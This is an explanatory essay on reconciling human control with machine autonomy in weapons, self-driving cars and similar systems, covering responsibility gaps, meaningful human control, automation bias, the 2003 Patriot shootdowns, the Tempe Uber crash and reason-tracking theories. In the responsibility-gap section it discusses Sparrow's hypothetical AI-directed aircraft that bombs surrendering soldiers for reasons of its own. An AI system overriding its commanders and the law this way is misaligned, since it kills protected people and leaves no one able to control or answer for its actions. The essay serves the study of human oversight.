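# Ways of reconciling human control with autonomy in weapons and robots, and what each gives up

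## Why human control and machine autonomy pull against each other

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces want such weapons because they can act faster, farther away or in greater numbers than people can direct. But no person makes the decisions left to the weapon at that moment, and some of those decisions determine who dies. Makers of self-driving cars and surgical robots face a related difficulty. The problem has no established name, but "control–autonomy dilemma" describes it fairly. More autonomy leaves people with less direct control over what a machine does, while keeping direct control means losing the benefits of autonomy.

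### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on what a weapon does, regardless of its appearance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such a weapon can start an attack when its sensors detect something that matches a stored target description, so the person who launched it may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet the definition. A remotely piloted drone does not meet it if the operator makes every decision about targets and force. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selecting and attacking targets the *critical functions* of a weapon. A missile that only steers itself around a hill has some autonomy, but not in those functions.

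Military usage also sorts weapons by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing and attacking. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, distinguishes three positions:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack.
- **On the loop:** the machine attacks without waiting for approval, but a person can stop it.
- **Off the loop:** after launch, no person can guide the machine or stop it.

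These labels describe what a person can do, but not how well that person understands the weapon or the scene in front of it. Wood points out that an operator who presses the release button may understand neither.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians (distinction), refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, also list military necessity and the rule against weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. They stress that it is people who obey or break these rules, and that weighing likely civilian deaths against a military advantage takes moral as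 well as legal judgement.

### What autonomy buys

The oldest argument for autonomy is speed. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, predicted that in some kinds of fighting, especially air combat, survival would often depend on decisions made faster than a person can make them. Human control also depends on radio links, which an enemy can jam and terrain or weather can break. A robot force that waits for human permission stops working when its links go down. And once one country fields weapons that need no operator, every other country has a strong reason to do the same.

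El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reported in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones now have a function called target lock. Its source was Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, who spoke to Business Insider. An operator identifies the target by eye and marks it for the guidance software, which then keeps tracking it. If Russian jamming cuts the satellite positioning, the video or the command link during the last seconds of flight, the drone continues to the marked target. The function also helps when there is no jamming. For example, the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its link when it dives steeply.

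This autonomy is limited because a person still picks the target. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Zhluktenko said that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a large degree. But the operator loses the chance to call off the attack if something changes in those last seconds. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, may have gone further. Ukraine says that when some of its drones lost their signal, they used AI to follow a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target.

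UNIAN describes a smaller army's hope that autonomy might also let one person direct many drones at once. This gain would come entirely from leaving each operator fewer decisions to make. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert doubts that the operator will disappear even in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may develop an error on the way and end up threatening friendly troops or civilians.

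### The dilemma in four premises

Put as an argument, the dilemma runs as follows.

1. The gains from autonomy are large enough that people have good reason to pursue them.
2. A machine delivers those gains only if no person directs its individual actions as they happen.
3. People control a machine only if some person directs its individual actions as they happen.
4. People must keep control of any machine that can kill or badly injure someone.

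If premises 2 and 3 are both true, a machine that delivers the gains is outside human control. People then have good reason to build a machine that they must not build.

Wheeler argues in *Autonomy* that a self-driving car defeats its purpose if it has to ask a person before it classifies an object or acts. But letting it proceed without asking exposes people to its mistakes and leaves it unclear whom to blame. His example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle (she was pushing one). About a second before impact, it determined that it needed to brake urgently, but the engineers had not given the car automatic emergency braking because they feared false alarms would make it behave erratically. That left emergency braking to the safety driver,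 who did not brake in time.

Matthias (2004) illustrates in *The responsibility gap* why human supervision cancels the gains from autonomy. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. If there were enough pathologists to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Sparrow finds the same "obvious tension" in weapons, because the military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons for letting them choose targets and open fire.

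Still, premise 2 is too strong. Target lock makes a weapon resistant to jamming while a person continues to choose every target, so at least one of the gains requires giving up only a few seconds of control. Reacting faster than a human can, or having one operator run a great many drones, requires giving up far more. The proposed responses differ partly on how much control people must give up for each gain.

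| Response | Premise its supporters reject | What they hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an operator | 2: the gains require that nobody directs each action | A person can approve or stop each attack without losing too much of the gain |
| Redefine control | 3: control means directing each action | Control means that the machine responds to the relevant human reasons |
| Build control into the machine | 3: control means directing each action | Designers can secure control through the way the machine works |
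| Fix limits before launch | 3: control means directing each action | Limits on place, time, force and targets are control, exercised earlier |
| Move control to organisations | 3: control means directing each action | Reviews, approvals and audits can do what a single operator cannot |
| Assign responsibility without control | 4, in part: answerability requires control | Someone can fairly answer for harm by a machine that nobody controlled |
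| Forbid the autonomy | 1: the gains are worth pursuing | For some weapons, the gains do not justify the loss of control |

Four of the seven approaches challenge the idea that control means directing each action as it happens. Whether they succeed depends on why people need control, and much of the literature starts with the need to assign blame.

### Machines that nobody can answer for

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With traditional machines, the operating manual determines who had control. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over responsibility. For example, someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is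 responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how easy each stretch was, and uses them to steer. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered only after reaching Mars. Reinforcement learning makes some mistakes unavoidable because the machine improves by trial and error. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for such cases, in which nobody had enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it. He thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up machines of this kind.

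*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes a responsibility gap, in which no one is at fault, from cases in which several people are at fault and it is hard to work out each one's share. The 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which killed nearly 200 people, was a case of the second kind. The paper denies that autonomous systems need create responsibility gaps.

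Matthias sets a strict standard for control. He seems to require that the maker could have predicted or averted the particular mistake, and he dismisses statistical assurances because they cannot rule out error. Yet he concedes in a footnote about an adaptive office lift that its manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly disclosing the dangers. This concession matters more for weapons, because their users know beforehand that a mistake can kill.

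Sparrow applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. He rules out malfunction and confused orders. The AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and a human pilot who acted on them would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI made the decision.

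The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will at some point make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them in such cases would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But if the machine chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine what it does, and Sparrow thinks punishing the officer becomes unfair. Punishing the machine makes sense only if its suffering could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would achieve nothing. Sparrow compares robots with child soldiers, who are autonomous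 enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to answer for what they do.

He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He writes that killing without anyone to answer for it means treating the enemy "like vermin".

Sparrow's conclusion applies to fewer weapons than it may appear to. He is concerned with machines that form and revise something like reasons of their own, and he grants that existing weapons resemble artillery. Wood holds that present systems, and those likely in the near future, are not agents and execute processes without making decisions in any meaningful sense. On that view, it remains reasonable to blame the officer who launches one. But even with present technology, putting a person in the loop does not by itself close the responsibility gap. Sparrow gives the example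 of a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has labelled hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but relies entirely on the label, and if the label is wrong, it is far from obvious that the pilot deserves the blame.

### From "meaningful human control" to "human judgment and control"

In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, commented on the United Kingdom's policy on autonomous weapons and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The word "meaningful" was central to the demand, because a person can have a button to press without having the kind of control that counts morally and legally.

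The phrase spread quickly, and many states welcomed the idea in May 2014 when they discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, attributed some of the idea's appeal to the fact that governments could discuss it without technical knowledge. The paper also noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. It raised the same dilemma again by asking how anyone could exercise such control when the enemy has jammed the communications link or when machines act faster than humans can react.

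Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They found that people used the phrase in two ways. Some saw it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people could comply with existing law. Others wanted a separate legal requirement, which a weapon could fail even if its use broke no existing rule.

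The group of governmental experts that meets under the convention now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood suggests that some states came to see the older phrase as too political, and he regards the new one as a later version of the same idea. "Judgment" was already the American term. A US directive of 2012 required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UNIDIR considered judgment more passive than control. The combined phrase seems to leave states room to disagree about how much control each attack needs. In November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument without settling whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

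### What people need control for

Neither wording specifies what control has to achieve. Horowitz and Scharre identified three worries behind the demand for human control: that nobody will be accountable when a weapon strikes the wrong target, that people will give up moral responsibility for killing, and that militaries will field weapons they cannot control. Scholars of law and ethics have drawn on similar worries to define three roles for the person in control, which can be used to assess every response to the dilemma.

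- **Preventing errors.** A person should catch mistakes that the machine's own safeguards miss. Machines can fail where people would not: Wheeler recounts an experiment in which researchers altered photographs of cars so slightly that no human eye could see the change, and a network that had learned to recognise cars classed them as something else.
- **Keeping someone answerable.** Some person should stand close enough to the attack, in knowledge and intention, that a court could fairly try that person if the attack was a crime.
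- **Having a moral agent make the decision.** On this view, a machine that cannot understand the loss of a life affronts the dignity of the person it kills, however accurate it is.

A response can satisfy one of these measures and fail another. A weapon that never erred would still face the objection from dignity. Having an officer sign for whatever a weapon does gives the court a defendant but does not prevent the weapon's errors. Matthias and Sparrow are concerned mainly with answerability, so even a complete solution to the responsibility gap would leave the other two roles unfilled. Ukraine's target lock does fairly well by comparison, since a person chose the target and can answer for the choice. It is weaker at preventing error, because the operator can do nothing if a civilian walks into view in the seconds after the link drops.

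## Keeping an operator who approves or can stop each attack

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, observe that governments usually respond to concerns about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. The machine searches, tracks and aims, and a person approves or can veto each attack. Supporters expect this arrangement to preserve most of the gains from autonomy.

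In theory, this arrangement fills all three roles of control, because the person who checks for errors also makes the decision and can answer for it. It also satisfies people who demand a human decision in each attack. It delays each attack by a few seconds, which matters little if the weapon's main advantage is its range or its ability to watch the sky all night. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* calls the operator's part in preventing mistaken shootdowns essential, but says the right balance between person and machine is hard to achieve.

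A second check can also reduce the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, and that an operator catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. The unit then fires at only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. But this works only if the operator has some independent way of judging the aircraft. An operator who sees only the machine's label and track will usually repeat the machine's mistake. Many problems with human supervision take away either that independence or the time to use it.

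### Too little time

In another invented example, a system proposes 12 attacks a minute, and an operator needs 20 seconds to review each one properly. Each minute of fighting then requires 240 seconds of reviewing, so the unit needs four people reviewing without pause. A single reviewer gets through three proposals a minute and falls behind by nine. After ten minutes, 90 proposals are waiting, which is half an hour's work. The reviewer could keep up by spending five seconds on each, but that is too short for a proper review. Journalists have reported very short reviews of machine-proposed targets in Gaza.

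Unreviewed attacks do not happen if a person must approve each one (in the loop), so the force loses the speed it wanted, but they go ahead if the person can only stop them (on the loop). Adding reviewers shortens the queue, but each attack still waits 20 seconds, which is too long for some targets. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that defending against ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly in each step. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. He thinks crews who supervise the machine too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

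### Fading attention, misplaced trust and lost skill

People also supervise machines badly when they have plenty of time. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. The classic design automates the routine work and leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases without the daily practice that the routine work used to provide.

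An operator with little to do first loses vigilance. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator then loses *situational awareness*, the ability to perceive what is going on, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. According to Hawley, operators in this state are slower to notice that something is wrong and take longer to regain control. Their hands-on skill also declines. This decline is already a significant problem for pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls, and Hawley expects it among the "drivers" of self-driving cars.

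The operator also learns to trust the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and *automation complacency* is the related failure to monitor the machine closely enough to notice an error. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of complacency in several settings, including simulated industrial monitoring (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) and air traffic control (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001). Complacency is lower in simple tasks. It also depends on how often the machine fails, because people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

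That last result is a problem for anyone who relies on an operator, because as engineers improve a machine, its supervisor becomes more likely to miss the errors that remain. The improved machine may still make fewer mistakes overall, but the operator contributes less to its safety. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the machines had become faster and more reliable while Bainbridge's ironies remained.

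### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its makers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are much easier to confuse with one another.

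During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, each with a crew at the controls. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two brought down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

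The F/A-18 was shot down even though commanders had tried to strengthen human control. After the Tornado incident, they told units to keep their launchers on standby so that a person could take a second look before the system fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once it had a hostile track and a ready launcher. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker found the F/A-18.

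The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the 30 days of fighting included nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, so the system had many chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The Board also blamed friend-or-foe identification equipment that performed very poorly, and weak data links that could leave a battery "very much alone". Automation bias contributed to the shootdowns, but because of these faults even a sceptical operator would have had little information with which to check how the system had identified an aircraft.

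The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for such approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The change probably made friendly aircraft safer, but it gave up the fast defence that the Army had automated the system to provide.

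Misidentification is still a danger. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 an American warship shot down a US fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Tempe, second by second

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 also had a supervisor, a safety driver who was supposed to watch the road with her hands close to the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, its cameras and braking tests at the scene. The braking tests show the last moment at which the car could have stopped in time.

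| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| about 2 | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| about 1 | The safety driver looks up |
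| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer left |

The NTSB, which describes the brakes more fully than Wheeler does, reports that Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Uber's own system could brake, but in an emergency it waited one second in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, the system did not brake hard just to soften the impact. The table shows that by the time the software recognised the emergency, it was too late to stop. Even a driver who reacted instantly at that point could only have reduced the impact or tried to swerve, so to prevent the crash, the safety driver had to spot the pedestrian herself.

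The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, so supporters of human supervision can fairly say that such a driver would probably have saved a life. But Uber's driver was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The car was driving itself round a route that Uber's test fleet had covered about 50,000 times. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and had rarely looked at the video it recorded of its drivers.

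### Measuring what the operator contributes

The people in these cases were distracted, misinformed or too trusting. Douer and Meyer ask how much an operator would contribute if none of this were true. Their Responsibility Quantification model, ResQu for short, considers a weapon that classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator who sees this label, adds her own observations and has the last word. The operator's share of responsibility is

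Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where Y is the machine's label and X is the operator's choice to attack or abort. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives 0 when the choice is certain and 1 when two options are equally likely. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once we know the machine's label. If the label always settles what she does, her share is 0. If it tells us nothing about what she will do, her share is 1.

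For an invented case, take 100 objects.

| | Operator attacks | Operator aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels it a target | 45 | 5 |
| Machine labels it not a target | 5 | 45 |

She attacks 50 of the 100, so H(X) is 1 bit. Whichever label the machine gives, she goes against it one time in ten, so H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and her share is 47 percent. If she went against the label only one time in 50, her share would fall to 14 percent.

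Douer and Meyer modelled a rational operator working with a machine and varied how well each could tell targets from other objects. They measured this ability by how far apart the two kinds of object appear relative to the noise. They assumed that person and machine draw on different evidence and that the operator knows how good the machine is. If both are accurate and equally good, the operator's share is between 40 and 60 percent. It drops below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as good. The operator in this model defers because that is the best policy, not out of laziness or bias. The model gives the same share whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it, because it ignores time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

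They also found that when the machine is three times as good as the operator, her share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if her threshold for attacking is at least ten times higher or lower than the machine's. She might, for instance, consider killing a civilian far worse than the designers did. This is some support for having a moral agent make the decision, since the operator's values can affect what happens even when her eyesight adds almost nothing.

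An operator with a low share may still be useful, because the formula measures how much influence the operator has, not whether that influence is good. An operator who tossed a coin for every object would score 100 percent. One who overruled the machine once in 1,000 cases would score about 1 percent in the example above, even if every veto saved lives. The model also describes an ideal, and both what people actually contribute and what they believe they contributed may differ from it. Douer and Meyer (2019) therefore treat the three as separate quantities in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*.

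### Better displays, more training and adjustable autonomy

Defenders of supervision can reply that these are failures of design and preparation. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. ResQu suggests that showing the machine's own conclusion more clearly would add little, but that a separate source of evidence, such as a camera image beside a radar track, would give the operator something to contribute.

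But such improvements can backfire. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation. Uber's tablet, for example, made it easier for test crews to record what the car was doing, so Uber decided that one person could do the work of two. That person then sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, with no colleague to keep watch. After the crash Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts the driver, and sends a report to a supervisor, when the driver looks away for several seconds. This seems an improvement, but it doubles the number of people needed to supervise each self-driving car.

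Training helped Patriot crews up to a point. They now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training substantially and that soldiers moved on before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. It is also difficult to use simulators to train people for the extreme situations in which they are most needed. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work, but he says that a weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

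*Adjustable autonomy* varies the machine's freedom with the situation. A crew might approve every shot when many friendly aircraft are nearby, but let the system fire by itself when missiles arrive faster than people can review them. This is the most promising of the replies because it gives up human approval only when waiting for it would make the defense too slow. It should also give operators the regular practice that those Bainbridge described lacked.

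Patriot's two modes were a crude version of this. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode was nearly all-or-none, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement. The crew also has to know which mode the machine is in. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. And a change of mode tends to come when the situation is most confusing, as in Tempe, where a driver who was looking at her phone had to handle the emergency.

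Whether control passes from person to machine or from machine to person also matters. Automatic emergency braking takes over from the driver when there is no time left for a human to react. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Braking for a false alarm usually does limited harm, but firing a weapon because of one may kill the wrong people. The closest military equivalent to emergency braking would be a system that can abort an attack by itself but needs a person to begin one. Such a system would not help a crew facing more missiles than it can review.

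### The operator who takes the blame

If supervision often gives the operator so little influence, her presence may also do harm by drawing blame away from the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, as the ethnography organisation EPIC summarises the idea, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. This can happen by accident or by design.

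The Patriot tactical director came close to this position. An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor after launch, when the board believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he does not believe those who launched the missile knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18. He traces the failure to decisions developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier.

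Tempe is a less clear case. Prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Vasquez had the least say in how the car worked, but she had some control, since she could have watched the road. It does not seem unfair to hold her partly responsible, but it does seem unfair that she alone faced a criminal charge when the NTSB had listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against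 complacency among the causes.

Before blaming an operator, a court would need to ask whether she had enough information to recognise the mistake, whether she had enough time to act on it, and whether her employer had given her a task that an ordinary person can sustain for a whole shift. If the answer to any of these questions is no, convicting her leaves the responsibility gap open and makes it less likely that anyone will look for the people who designed the job.

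## Redefining control as responsiveness to human reasons

An operator can have her foot over the brake and still have little control. Some philosophers think people can also control a machine when nobody directs its individual actions. On this view, control means that the machine's behaviour depends in the right way on people's reasons. If they are right, premise 3 of the dilemma is false, and a machine can act too fast for any operator and still be under human control.

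Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed this idea for weapons, starting from an older debate about free will. Human actions have causes in genes, upbringing and circumstances, so philosophers have long asked how anyone can be responsible for what she does. *Compatibilists* reply that a person can still be responsible for an action with such causes, as long as she had the right kind of control over it. A compatibilist can therefore hold that a person can sometimes remain responsible for a decision she delegates to a machine, even if causes alone determine what the machine does.

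The compatibilists Fischer and Ravizza (1998) call the right kind of control *guidance control*. A person has it only if the process in her that leads to her action meets two conditions.

The process that leads a person to act must be *moderately reason-responsive*. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the process would lead her to recognise that reason and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and know that she ought to help, yet be unable to leave the house because her fear determines what she does, whatever reasons she has.

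The process must also be her own. She has to understand that her choices affect the world and that other people may judge her for them. A brainwashed person's process fails this condition. But someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin meets it, and is still responsible for the result.

Neither condition requires that she could have changed the outcome on the day. Under the theory, control depends on how the process that actually operated would have behaved if the reasons had been different. The theory therefore appeals to anyone who wants to keep control of a machine without an operator standing by.

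### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine, its designers, its users and the screens between them as parts of the process by which people act. They then turn the two conditions into requirements engineers can work to, in the spirit of value-sensitive design, which builds moral values into technology from the start.

*Tracking* takes the place of reason-responsiveness. A system tracks something if its behaviour would be different if that thing were different, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a targeting system tracks the presence of children at a target if:

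- it would report children if children were there, and
- it would not report children if there were none.

Getting the right answer is not enough, because a system can get it for the wrong reason. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies well, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

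A controlled weapon has to track both the relevant facts and the reasons people have for acting on them. If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to call off an attack, the system must call it off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this response need not be perfectly reliable and that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for its reliability.

*Tracing* replaces ownership. It requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her answerable for it. The term comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who cannot control his car when he hits someone. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a pilot who will depend on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do what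 he ought to, and its engineers should make that check feasible.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know those limits but assume the commanders are responsible for how the weapon is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. No one then satisfies the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone means well.

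### Why autonomous weapons fail the test

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a robot which starts attacks without supervision in surroundings as disorderly as a modern battlefield is not under meaningful human control. It is likely to fail tracking because it cannot follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that the law requires of the soldiers who sent it. It also cannot adjust to enough of the morally important facts around it, such as whether a civilian appears to have joined the armed resistance.

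Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were judging the robots of 2018, and they leave open that future weapons might pass. They agree with the legal scholar Roorda that a person can control a weapon from a distance in time as well as space. Roorda thought it would be enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Following a procedure that requires these judgements would not ensure that she is able to make them.

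### One car behind a cyclist

A self-driving car shows how the two conditions work in a less extreme case. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a video of a Tesla that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The opposite lane is visibly empty, but the car is not allowed to cross the double solid lines to enter it. The car stays behind the cyclist for a long time.

Several people have reasons that bear on what the machine should do. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises a scheme by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that orders these reasons by how close they are to the machine's behaviour. The driver's immediate intentions, such as slowing down now or passing this cyclist, are *proximal*. Her plan for the journey is further away. Society's norms and values are at the *distal* end, and include the ban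 on crossing the lines and the concern for life that justifies it.

We can test whether the car tracks these reasons by changing one and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If a lorry appears in the opposite lane, the car should stay where it is. If the authorities repaint the road with a broken line, it should start treating passing as an option. A car can track reasons well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Mecacci's example of a car that brakes, merges and yields perfectly but does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

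Tracing means finding someone who understood that the car might follow a cyclist like this, or might cross the line, and who accepted that she would have to answer for it. An engineer at the manufacturer could be that person even if the driver is not. The manufacturer can also make tracking easier by simplifying the car's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control on a road where it has a separate lane.

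### Whose reasons count

The cyclist case is hard because the reasons conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car must be able to obey all the traffic rules, which suggests that it should stay behind. But most of the automated-vehicle experts Suryana and colleagues rely on recommended overtaking, despite the ban. The tracking condition cannot settle this disagreement, since both sides could accept it and still differ about what it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this, and their definition requires only that the reasons be human ones, whether they belong to the user, the designer, the legislator or someone else.

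According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track *normative* reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than *motivating* reasons, which happen to move someone. A car would then not have to respond to a driver's urge to race home merely because she feels it. But the cyclist's comfort, the passenger's time and the traffic law all seem to be good reasons, so the conflict between them remains.

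Engineers can make the conflict explicit. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores each path the car might take by how well it fits each person's reasons, with adjustable weights. Here is a simplified version with invented scores from 0 to 1.

| | Lawmakers | Passenger | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
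| Overtake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

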